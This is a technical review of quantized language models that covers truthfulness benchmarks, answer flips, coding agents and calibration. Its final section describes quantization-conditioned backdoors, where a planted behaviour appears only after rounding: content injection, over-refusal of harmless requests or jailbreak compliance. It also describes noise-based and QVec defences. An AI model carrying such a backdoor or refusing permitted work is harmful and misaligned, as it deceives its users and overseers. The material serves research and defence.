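The multiple-choice version (MC1) and the written version can give different results because they use different outputs of the model. On MC1, if a true answer is only slightly more probable than a popular misconception, a small rounding error can reverse their order, and the model loses the point. In the written version, the model picks the most likely token at each step, and its answer may not resemble any of the listed options. Rounding can then reorder the options without changing what the model writes.

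A model can also score well on truth without answering. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, and the model is prompted to reply that way unless it is completely certain. One of the six examples in the prompt gives this reply to a question about the square root of a banana. If rounding makes a model decline more often, the extra refusals can hide an increase in false answers. That may have happened at 4 bits, where Llama-3.1-8B's informativeness fell by about 4 points while its truth score held steady.

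The 1x16 model's informativeness instead rose from 27.5 to 44.2, about seven standard errors, which is the only reason its combined score improved. Rounding to 2 bits can't have added to its factual knowledge, and its multiple-choice score got worse. More likely, it less often followed the instruction to decline, perhaps because of the extra training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Its full-precision models chose "Unknown" on some two-option questions when the prompt offered it. Without that option, they answered the same questions correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

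The combined score is also flawed because the product of two percentages is not the share of answers that are both true and informative. If a model declines 60 of 100 questions and gives specific but false answers to the other 40, the 60 refusals count as true and the 40 false answers count as informative. The product is 24%, but none of the answers is both. From the percentages in the table, the share that is both could be from 0% to 27% for the original Llama-3.1-8B and from 4% to 44% for the 1x16 model. Because these ranges overlap, the share could be higher or lower in the 1x16 model than in the original.

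The informativeness score may also partly measure truth, because GPT-4o may have marked some answers as uninformative for being false. The original model's truth and informativeness scores add up to only 87.6%, so at least 12% of its answers were neither true nor informative. Polite refusals count as true, so these answers can't all be refusals.

### Prompts that tell the model to lie

Fu and colleagues then added instructions before the true/false statements. An honest prompt described the model as an assistant that always tells the truth, a neutral one as a judge of correctness, and a deceptive one as an assistant that always lies. GPT-4o reworded each prompt five times, making 18 prompts including the originals. Accuracy stayed fairly stable under the honest and neutral prompts but varied widely under the deceptive ones, which often turned correct answers into false ones.

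Deceptive prompts also misled the full-precision models, so the paper's results don't support its abstract, which presents susceptibility to them as a weakness of quantized models. To show a special weakness, the team would need to find that accuracy drops more between honest and deceptive prompts in the quantized model than in the original. They plot accuracy for each prompt but don't compare these drops, and they leave the effect of quantization on susceptibility to future work.

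Even a larger drop would be hard to interpret, because a model that lies when told to is following instructions, and one that followed them perfectly would score close to zero. A badly damaged model might ignore the instruction, still answer truthfully and appear more robust than the original. Fu and colleagues suggest, but did not try, a fairer test: presenting a false claim as something other people believe and asking for the model's view.

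They also recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations just before it answered and trained a simple classifier on them to separate true statements from false ones, using five topics for training and a sixth for testing. The classifier's accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off near 100%, with almost identical curves for the 16-bit and 4-bit AWQ models and for honest and deceptive prompts. So neither 4-bit rounding nor an instruction to lie erases the distinction between true and false from the model's activations.

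The paper calls this "knowing" the truth, but the classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to answer. Quantization also did some damage, since the gap between true and false statements, relative to the spread within each group, was widest in the original model. The classifier results cover only 4-bit AWQ, not the 2-bit models that did badly on negated statements.

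Similar classifiers work on TruthfulQA's own answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three NF4 models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The best classifier for each model would rank a true answer above a false one about 91% of the time. The study did not test the full-precision models, so it can't show how much quantization weakened this signal.

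### What DoLa recovers

DoLa is a decoding method that changes how the software chooses each token without changing the weights. It compares the predictions of the final layer with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. Fu and colleagues report that it reduces the damage from quantization. Each cell in the table gives Llama-3.1-8B's score with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa.

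| Version | MC1 | MC2 | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 38.6 / 37.1 | 58.7 / 66.5 | 60.1 / 64.1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 36.5 / 35.6 | 56.5 / 65.9 | 59.6 / 60.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 36.3 / 35.6 | 56.7 / 65.6 | 59.2 / 60.4 |
| AQLM-PV 1x16, 2 bits | 31.9 / 34.3 | 51.7 / 64.4 | 59.7 / 60.8 |
| AQLM-PV 2x8, 2 bits | 30.6 / 34.4 | 49.5 / 64.0 | 56.2 / 57.6 |

With DoLa, every quantized model scores higher on MC2 than the 16-bit model does without it. But DoLa also improves the 16-bit model, so the loss from quantization is the gap between the two when both use DoLa. On MC2, using DoLa on both models reduces the gap from about 2 points to less than 1 at 4 bits, and from 7–9 points to 2–2.5 at 2 bits.

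On written answers, DoLa raised the 16-bit model's truth score by 3.9 points but each quantized model's by only about 1. This widened the 4-bit model's deficit from less than 1 point to more than 3. DoLa makes quantized models more truthful on most of these measures but does not reliably close their gap with the 16-bit model.

DoLa also lowered the 16-bit model's MC1 score while raising MC2 by almost 8 points. MC2 can change a lot when the model divides its probability among the options differently, even if it doesn't rank the true answer first more often.

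### A larger quantized model or a smaller original

Lee and colleagues found that a 4-bit Llama-2-13B outscores the 16-bit Llama-2-7B on most tests while using less than half the memory, but scores lower on TruthfulQA and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. They conclude that quantization can damage a model's alignment.

Their TruthfulQA figures don't support this well. At 16 bits, the 7B model scored 45.3 on MC2 and the 13B model 44.0. At 4 bits, the 13B model scored 43.6 with AWQ and 41.7 with GPTQ. With AWQ, it trailed the 16-bit 7B model by 1.7 points, but 1.4 of those were already there before quantization. With GPTQ, quantization accounts for 2.2 of the 3.6 points. IFEval is the better example, because the 13B model led by about 2 points at full precision and trailed by about 2 once quantized to 4 bits.

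In the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, larger models were generally less truthful, which might explain why the 13B model started behind, but that trend does not hold across these newer chat models. The 16-bit Llama-2-70B scored 52.8, well above both smaller versions. Llama-3.1-70B at 4 bits scored at least 58.7, against 54.0 for the 16-bit 8B model, and the 4-bit 405B model beat the 16-bit 70B model by more than 4 points. The exception comes from a single pair of models whose full-precision scores differ by less than one standard error.

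The same table shows Llama-3.2-1B gaining 10 points on TruthfulQA from 4-bit AWQ. The score behind this gain, 53.82, is almost certainly a copying error, because it also appears in the two neighbouring columns for HellaSwag and MMLU.

### Recall, confidence and abstention

TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, so a steady score doesn't show that a model has retained ordinary facts. *Any-Rate* (2026) tested five 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. The best answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and two answered less than 1% correctly. A 2.5-bit version reached 42.2%. None of these versions used AQLM, so the 2-bit models in the TruthfulQA experiments may have retained more facts, but their steady TruthfulQA scores don't show whether they did.

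The benchmark also misses changes in confidence. A model that gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49% might, after quantization, give them 95% and 5%. MC1 would record no change, but software that sends uncertain answers to a person would no longer send this one. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, looked for such changes in eight 4-bit models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Across 72 combinations of model and test, NF4 lowered accuracy in 85% and widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in 67%. For GPTQ calibrated on WikiText, the figures were 76% and 58%.

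The choice of calibration data also affects TruthfulQA scores. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy with 4-bit AWQ was 53.3% after calibration on WikiText and 48.4% after calibration on a mixture that Yang and colleagues designed to preserve uncertainty. This 4.9-point difference is more than twice the 4-bit loss on MC1 for Llama-3.1-8B. With either calibration set, about a fifth of the answers differed from the full-precision model's.

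To study abstention, the team gave models SQuAD2 questions with passages that may or may not contain the answer, and asked whether each question was answerable. With GPTQ calibrated on WikiText, the share of questions that a model called answerable moved by 23 points on average. The best calibration mixture cut this to 10 points, or 0.9 points when the team left out Llama-3.2-1B, one of the eight models. These averages imply that the 1B model's share moved by about 73 points even with the best mixture, which accounts for most of the 10-point average.

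Measures of confidence can disagree as much as TruthfulQA's scores do. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. One measure, the chance that the model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, changed by at most 0.04 in any subject, and the order of the four subjects stayed the same. On another measure, which adjusts for how hard the questions are, arts and literature went from the best subject at 16 bits to the worst at about 5. Cacioli attributes the reversal to the adjustment, which divides by a small and unstable number.

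In longer tasks, a model can make far more errors while its score barely falls. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested models as customer-service agents that look up records and make changes by calling software tools. With 4-bit AWQ, Gemma-4-31B's share of calls to tools that were not on its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, but the share of tasks it completed fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. Qwen-3.6-27B rarely made this mistake at either 16 or 4 bits.

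Gemma's task score changed little at 4 bits because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only the tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. The 4-bit model rarely made new kinds of errors, with only 0.18% of its invalid calls naming a tool that the original had never wrongly called.

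## Coding scores and changed answers in 69 quantized models

Some popular models are available in hundreds of quantized versions, and running a full set of benchmarks on every one takes a lot of compute. People often choose between them by measuring how far each version's predictions differ from the original model's, which takes less compute. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with benchmark scores for 69 quantized versions of two models. The measure could be used to identify the badly damaged versions but not to rank the good ones.

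All four researchers list an affiliation with ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models, and 18 of the 69 versions are ByteShape's own. The remaining 51 come from four other publishers.

### The models and the distance measure

All 69 versions are GGUF files. Twenty-eight are versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and use between 2.17 and 6.14 bits per weight. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a general model from Alibaba that has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The other 41 are versions of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral that uses all its weights for every token, and range from 1.88 to 9.84 bits per weight.

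The tests include the coding benchmarks HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench's creators keep adding new programming-contest problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The other tests cover instruction following, tool calling, mathematics and general knowledge. The paper averages the test scores into one composite for each version and does not list the coding scores separately.

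The distance measure is called KL divergence. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If $p(i)$ is the original model's probability for token $i$ and $q(i)$ is the quantized version's, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%. A version that gives them 70% and 30% has a divergence of 0.026, and one that gives them 50% each has a divergence of 0.19. Nikolić and colleagues averaged the divergence over passages from Wikipedia articles. The table shows some of their results, with composite scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

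| Model | Bits per weight | KL divergence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 6.14 | 0.008 | 72.4 |
| | 5.16 | 0.014 | 72.8 |
| | 4.15 | 0.050 | 73.1 |
| | 3.15 | 0.084 | 70.8 |
| | 2.71 | 0.192 | 68.5 |
| | 2.17 | 0.273 | 65.4 |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 8.50 | 0.001 | 69.6 |
| | 4.86 | 0.022 | 69.6 |
| | 3.89 | 0.068 | 68.3 |
| | 3.01 | 0.294 | 63.1 |
| | 2.34 | 0.799 | 53.6 |
| | 2.29 | 1.280 | 34.8 |
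| | 1.88 | 3.520 | 8.9 |

The paper's counts of how many versions come within certain percentages of the original's composite imply full-precision composites of about 72 for Qwen and 70 for Devstral, so neither model loses anything measurable at 4 to 5 bits. At about 3 bits, Qwen loses 1 to 2 points and Devstral loses 4 to 7. Below that, scores depend heavily on the quantization recipe. Devstral's versions at 2.34 and 2.29 bits are almost the same size, but they come from different publishers and score 19 points apart.

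### Where KL divergence stops predicting scores

Across all versions of a model, those with a larger divergence tend to have a lower composite. The rank correlation, which is −1 when two rankings are exactly opposite and 0 when they are unrelated, is −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Most of this correlation comes from the damaged versions. It is 0.00 among the 17 Qwen versions closest to the original (divergence of at most 0.064) and −0.24 among the 16 closest Devstral versions (divergence of at most 0.027), which is not statistically significant.

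| Test | Qwen, all | Devstral, all | Qwen, close | Devstral, close | Qwen, distant | Devstral, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.19 | −0.63 | +0.20 | −0.14 | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.65 | −0.92 | +0.08 | −0.20 | −0.87 | −0.96 |
| MMLU | +0.39 | −0.89 | −0.54 | −0.22 | +0.50 | −0.98 |
| Composite | −0.72 | −0.86 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants of the measure, including perplexity, longer passages and the share of positions where both models give the same token the highest probability. None correlated significantly with the composite among the close versions.

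They also measured divergence on the models' own answers to LiveCodeBench problems. In five close Qwen versions, it was only 8% to 22% higher on the problems a version failed than on those it solved. They then compared ByteShape's 3.93-bit version with each of the five on problems that only one of the two had solved. The version with the lower divergence was the one that solved the problem 42% to 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

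These results suit ByteShape, because its 4.15-bit Qwen version has the highest composite in the group despite a divergence of 0.050, against 0.033 for a rival of almost the same size. That is no reason to dismiss the finding, but the evidence has other weaknesses. The groups of close versions are small, and the 95% intervals for their correlations run from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral. The team also set the cut-offs so that the correlation below them would not be significant, so the lack of a significant correlation is partly a result of that choice. They repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original's composite and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23, but selecting versions with nearly equal scores also weakens any correlation.

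Noise in the benchmarks may explain much of the result. Two publishers released Devstral versions in the same format, Q6_K, with the same size (6.56 bits per weight) and the same divergence (0.0027), yet one has a composite of 71.1 and the other 69.7. Apart from the 71.1, all the close Devstral versions score between 69.0 and 70.0. If chance alone can move a composite by a point, no measure could predict the order of these versions, and rerunning the benchmarks might change it. The safest reading is that the close versions are too similar for these tests to separate.

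The MMLU prompt asks for only the letter of the answer and gives five examples in that form, but Qwen3.6 starts to reason instead. The scoring program often fails to find a letter and marks the answer wrong, even when the model seems to have the right one. The same thing happens with the full-precision model, so rounding is not the cause, and Nikolić and colleagues left MMLU out of the Qwen composite.

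They describe the effect as an offset common to every version. But a constant offset would not change the ranking, and across all 28 versions, those further from the original tend to score higher on MMLU. Perhaps heavily quantized versions more often answer with only the letter, which would raise their scores even as their knowledge declines. Someone who saw only these MMLU scores might conclude that stronger quantization helps.

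### Gains, losses and flips

A score can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose the original model answers $R$ of $N$ questions correctly. The quantized version gets $L$ of those wrong (losses) and gets $G$ of the others right (gains). It now has $R - L + G$ correct answers, so

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{G - L}{N} .$$

If a quantized model fails 8 of HumanEval's 164 problems that the original solved, and solves 5 that the original failed, its score falls by 1.8 points. The score falls by the same amount with 28 losses and 25 gains. The drop depends only on losses minus gains, so it doesn't show that 13 results changed in the first case and 53 in the second.

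Nikolić and colleagues found that, among the close versions, KL divergence correlated with the total number of losses and gains, at +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with the share of changes that were gains was weak and not significant. They suggest that this makes sense for code because many programs can solve the same problem, so a version that departs from the original's wording may still produce a correct one.

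Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had earlier called these changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found that 4-bit versions of five chat models from the Llama-2 and Yi families usually lost less than 2 points on MMLU, while 4% to 11% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B-chat scored 0.9 points higher than the original, although 18% of answers flipped.

Gains come close to losses even though, on a four-option question, a right answer can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's lower confidence when it is wrong. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B-chat's top option led the runner-up by an average of 0.72 in probability when the model was right and 0.49 when it was wrong, and rounding can overturn a small lead more easily than a large one. With 4-bit GPTQ, the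 model changed 9.3% of its right answers and 15.3% of its wrong ones. The paper's other figures imply that almost half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected from a random choice among the other three options, so the correct option was probably often a close second.

### Testing losses against gains

Counting flips helps because losses and gains partly cancel out in the score. With 4-bit GPTQ, the same model's MMLU score fell by 0.58 points, from 47.21%, but 8.26% of the questions flipped. Of the 14,042 questions, about 621 went from right to wrong and about 539 from wrong to right.

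McNemar's test ignores every question that both versions got right or both got wrong. If quantization had no real effect on accuracy, each remaining question would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The test asks how surprising the imbalance would be in that case:

$$z = \frac{L - G}{\sqrt{L + G}} = \frac{621 - 539}{\sqrt{621 + 539}} \approx 2.4$$

A value beyond 2 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the loss is probably real. When there are few flips, researchers calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead of using $z$.

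Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a different answer. The standard error of the difference would then be 0.60 points, and a loss of 0.58 would be only about one standard error. With pairing, the standard error is about 0.24 points. For scores near a proportion $p$ and a flip rate $f$, the two formulas are

$$\text{unpaired: } \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{paired: } \sqrt{\frac{f}{N}} .$$

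Here $2p(1-p)$ is 0.50 and $f$ is 0.083. The unpaired comparison would need six times as many questions to detect the same loss, because it doesn't cancel out the chance variation in which questions are in the test.

The losses and gains in this table follow from the score changes and flip rates that Dutta and colleagues report for MMLU.

| Model | Method | Change | Flips | Losses | Gains | Unpaired z | Paired z |
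|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GPTQ, 8 bits | +0.08 | 0.60% | 37 | 48 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.58 | 8.26% | 621 | 539 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.14 | 6.49% | 465 | 446 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.76 | 4.05% | 338 | 231 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Yi-34B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −1.71 | 7.05% | 615 | 375 | 3.3 | 7.6 |

The 70B model's loss of 0.76 points is very unlikely to be noise in a paired comparison, although it looks like noise in an unpaired one. The 13B model had more flips than the 70B model, but flips in the two directions almost balanced, so there is no good evidence that it lost accuracy.

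The test should count only answers that switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues also report that 12.53% of Llama-2-7B's answers changed, but this figure includes switches from one wrong answer to another, which do not affect the score. Using it would lower $z$ to 1.9 and make the loss look borderline.

A quantized model can have many flips, yet match the original's accuracy if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Dutta and colleagues argue that this loss of faithfulness matters because users expect a quantized model to be a drop-in replacement. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores out of ten, Llama-2-70B fell from 7.43 to 6.80 with 4-bit GPTQ, though it lost only 0.45 points on MMLU. Dutta and colleagues report that larger models with more flips on MMLU tend to do worse on MT-Bench.

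The smaller models don't follow this pattern. Llama-2-7B had more flips with 4-bit bitsandbytes than with GPTQ (10.65% against 8.26%), but its MT-Bench score fell less (0.06 points against 0.36). Dutta and colleagues attribute some of the small models' results to noise in GPT-4's marking, which is plausible with only 80 questions. The flip rate measures how many answers change, and whether a change does harm depends on the task.

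### Code models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Coding tests have few questions, so pairing is especially useful for them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Large Language Models*, Giagnorio, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) used AQLM, the codebook method, to quantize two older code models, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B. They tested the models on about 160 HumanEval problems in Python and in Java, with 20 attempts at each problem. The table gives pass@1.

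| Bits | Calibration text | CodeLlama, Python | CodeLlama, Java | DeepSeek, Python | DeepSeek, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | none | 29.8 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| 8 | general | 29.7 | 31.6 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| 4 | general | 29.1 | 30.7 | 45.2 | 41.4 |
| 3 | general | 24.3 | 26.5 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| 3 | half code | 28.2 | 28.4 | 43.7 | 39.1 |
| 2 | general | 16.4 | 14.1 | 27.6 | 23.2 |
| 2 | half code | 23.9 | 21.5 | 35.7 | 27.4 |

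The losses at 4 bits are small, as they were for Llama 3.1 on HumanEval. With general calibration text, both models lose about 4 to 6 points at 3 bits and 13 to 18 at 2 bits. The 3-bit files were only 0.2 GB smaller than the 4-bit ones (3.8 GB against 4.0 GB), so the space saved here is too small to justify the lower accuracy.

Calibrating with programming text instead of general text, which was mostly web pages, recovered a good part of the loss at 2 bits. The programming text was half code and half discussions from the website Stack Overflow, and it raised 2-bit scores by 4 to 8 points. It made little difference at 4 and 8 bits. The team also quantized models to 2 bits with general text and then trained them to imitate the originals. This helped too, but the scores in all four columns were lower than those from changing the calibration text.

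Giagnorio and colleagues used McNemar's test, but they seem to have counted every attempt as a separate question. On a Java test with 53 problems, they list 64 cases in which the original succeeded and a 4-bit version failed. Twenty attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less information than twenty different problems, and counting them separately makes a significant result too likely. On the Java test, 4-bit rounding lowered CodeLlama's score by 4.0 points and raised DeepSeek-Coder's by 3.3, and both changes came out as significant. The losses at 2 bits are large enough to be convincing despite this flaw.

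### Six methods at 4 bits

*Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) compared six quantization methods at 4 bits, with one attempt per task. Its largest test was BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that often require several software libraries. One of the methods, QuIP#, transforms the weights to spread out the rounding error, then replaces them with entries from a fixed codebook.

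| Method | CodeLlama-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 23 | 41 |
| AWQ | 22 | 41 |
| GPTQ | 21 | 41 |
| GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 21 | 40 |
| NF4 | 18 | 39 |
| AQLM | 27 | 41 |
| QuIP# | 12 | 32 |

Four differences were significant on this test. CodeLlama did worse with QuIP# and NF4 and better with AQLM, and Qwen2.5-Coder did worse with QuIP#. The reported failure rates and odds ratios imply that CodeLlama had about 155 losses and 30 gains with QuIP#, and about 91 losses and 147 gains with AQLM.

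AQLM's 4-point gain probably comes from something other than better programming, such as a change in how the model formats its answers. QuIP#'s losses may be partly due to the software used to quantize the models. Afrin and colleagues made the QuIP# versions themselves, using a framework they chose because it supports Qwen models, but they used ready-made AWQ, GPTQ, GGUF and NF4 versions from other publishers.

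In their smaller tests, even large differences in score can be statistically insignificant. On 53 Java problems, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 45% at full precision, 60% with NF4 and 32% with GPTQ. The 15-point gain with NF4 amounts to eight problems, and neither change from full precision was significant. Without the paired test, a reader might conclude that NF4 is much better than GPTQ for Java.

### Agents that run their own code

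A coding agent can run its program, read the error messages and try again, which might let it repair mistakes caused by rounding. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and on Devstral-Small-2507, an older model than the Devstral in the ByteShape study. The agents could run code up to five times on each of 115 contest problems, and the team ran the whole test three times, for 345 attempts per version.

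| Model | Method | BF16 score | 4-bit score | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | AWQ | 7.8 | 7.2 | 8 | 6 |
| | GPTQ | 7.8 | 6.7 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | AWQ | 11.3 | 9.3 | 9 | 2 |
| | GPTQ | 11.3 | 9.9 | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | AWQ | 13.9 | 10.7 | 16 | 5 |
| | GPTQ | 13.9 | 11.0 | 18 | 8 |
| Devstral-Small-2507 | AWQ | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7 | 12 |
| | GPTQ | 4.6 | 5.5 | 8 | 11 |

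The 32B model with AWQ had 16 losses and 5 gains. If quantization had no effect, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.027 under the exact McNemar test. That is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but the team made eight comparisons. In eight independent tests of harmless changes, at least one would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time. Correcting for this raises the probability to 0.21. When the team treated each problem's three attempts as a single unit, the probability was 0.051 before any correction.

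Mehboob and colleagues conclude that quantization has limited effect on final accuracy, but their counts suggest a loss for the Qwen models that the study was too small to confirm. Accuracy fell in all six Qwen comparisons, and with AWQ the three sizes together had 33 losses and 13 gains. The repeated attempts make this total less conclusive than it looks, but it is hard to dismiss. The 32B model's drop of 3.2 points amounts to almost a quarter of the problems it could solve before quantization. Running the code did not protect the larger Qwen models better than the smallest one.

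Some changes in behaviour were much clearer than the changes in score. At full precision, the 7B model solved 27 problems, 17 of them without running any code. With AWQ it solved 25 and ran its code every time, as the instructions required. Devstral, by contrast, made a valid attempt to run code on 8.7% of problems at full precision and only 1.2% with GPTQ. Most of its attempts were in the wrong format even at full precision.

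Agents may lose more accuracy on realistic work than on contest problems. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization lowered scores by 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. Averages like these do not show how an early mistake affects the later steps that build on it.

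## Defences that alter weights before quantization: why protection costs accuracy

A quantized model can also lose accuracy because someone deliberately changed its weights before rounding them. One reason to change them is to disable a quantization-conditioned backdoor, harmful behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only after quantization. The attacker publishes the model at full precision, and anyone who quantizes it unknowingly activates the behaviour.

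*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes how this works in language models. Quantization triggers the behaviour, so the prompt needs no secret trigger. The quantized model might insert a brand name into its answers (content injection), refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) or comply with harmful ones (jailbreak).

Checking the full-precision model doesn't reveal the attack, because most backdoor detectors look for unusual activations or neurons, and the behaviour is dormant until the model is quantized. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal it after quantization either. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) tested an attacked version of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. At INT8, it inserted the attacker's keyword into 92.9% of its answers but scored 39.3 on MMLU, against 39.0 at full precision.

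### Adding random noise

The backdoor depends on the weights' rounded values, so changing the weights slightly before quantization can disrupt it. The simplest defence adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to each weight and then quantizes the model as usual. Its only setting is the noise scale $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise.

The effect depends on how $\sigma$ compares with the rounding step $s$. If the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, the share that rounds to a different value is about $0.8\,\sigma/s$, as long as the noise is small compared with the step. The noise also adds to the rounding error, and the total variance becomes roughly

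$$\sigma^2 + \frac{s^2}{12}.$$

For a step of 0.005, which is a plausible size for a 4-bit model, this gives:

| Noise scale | Weights that round differently | Error variance, relative to rounding alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.6% | 1.005 |
| 0.001 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 49 |

Seo and colleagues tried the same three scales on real models. The next table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at INT8 under one of the three main attacks they studied. Each planted behaviour has its own attacked model, and "success" is the attack success rate on 150 prompts.

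| Noise scale | Injection: MMLU | Success | Over-refusal: MMLU | Success | Jailbreak: MMLU | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.7 | 0% | 25.1 | 2.0% | 24.4 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 55.0 | 0% | 53.6 | 0% | 54.9 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 58.0 | 0% | 53.4 | 1.3% | 57.6 | 7.3% |

The paper's averages imply that, with no defence, the attack success rates are about 55% for injection, 98% for over-refusal and 100% for jailbreak. Noise of 0.01 stops the attacks by destroying the model, which then scores no better than guessing on MMLU. Reducing the noise from 0.001 to 0.0001 recovers about 3 points of MMLU in two of the three models, but the jailbreak then works on 11 of the 150 prompts.

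The noise scale that works best for one model can fail on another. Under the same attack and format, noise of 0.0001 lowered jailbreak success on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only from 86% to 63%. Over-refusal rose from 55% to 84%, and even noise of 0.001 left over-refusal at 29%.

Lower bit-widths need more noise because their quantization steps are wider. Yang and colleagues also tested noise on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with a planted error that a trigger in the image activates after quantization. Noise at a scale of 0.0001 lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 8% at 8 bits, but only to 93% at 4 bits. More noise doesn't always give more protection. At 8 bits, the attack success rate was 7% with a noise scale of 0.001 but 43% with a scale of 0.01, which also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 89.5%.

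TruthfulQA would be misleading for choosing the noise scale. The Llama model with planted content injection scored 50.4 with noise of 0.01 and 44.6 with noise of 0.001, so the ruined model looks more truthful than the working one. These appear to be MC2 scores, which a model can get by spreading its probability over both true and false answers.

### QVec: moving weights against the rounding

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called QVec, which replaces random noise with a shift computed from the model's own rounding errors. It has four steps:

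1. The software quantizes the weights $W$ to get $Q(W)$.
2. It computes the shift that quantization caused, $\delta = Q(W) - W$.
3. It moves the original weights the opposite way, to $W' = W - \alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ sets how far.
4. It quantizes $W'$ and releases the result.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and two neighbouring permitted values are 0.08 and 0.18, with a midpoint of 0.13. A weight of 0.11 rounds to 0.08, so $\delta$ is −0.03. QVec moves the weight to 0.119, which still rounds to 0.08. A weight of 0.12 also rounds to 0.08, with a $\delta$ of −0.04, but QVec moves it to 0.132, which is past the midpoint and rounds to 0.18.

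Subtracting the shift might sound like a way of undoing the quantization error, but the second weight ends up further from its original value than before, 0.06 away instead of 0.04. With round-to-nearest, QVec leaves most quantized weights unchanged and sends those that were already close to a midpoint to their second-nearest value. If the weights are spread evenly, the share that changes is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

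or 23% when $\alpha$ is 0.3. The variance of the rounding error then rises by about a third.

The idea comes from research on "task vectors". The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model can encode what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it can remove that skill. Yang and colleagues treat $\delta$ as a task vector for the malicious behaviour. They found that quantizing an attacked model consistently lowered its loss on the planted behaviour, while quantizing a clean model changed that loss only slightly and usually raised it. This is good evidence that $\delta$ contains the harmful change, but not that it contains little else. Every quantized model has a $\delta$, including models nobody has attacked.

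To test whether the direction of the shift matters, they shuffled the values of $\delta$ within each layer, which keeps their sizes but assigns them to the wrong weights. The shuffled version worked best at an $\alpha$ of about 0.8, while the original needed only 0.2 to 0.4. They conclude that the correction has to oppose the malicious direction.

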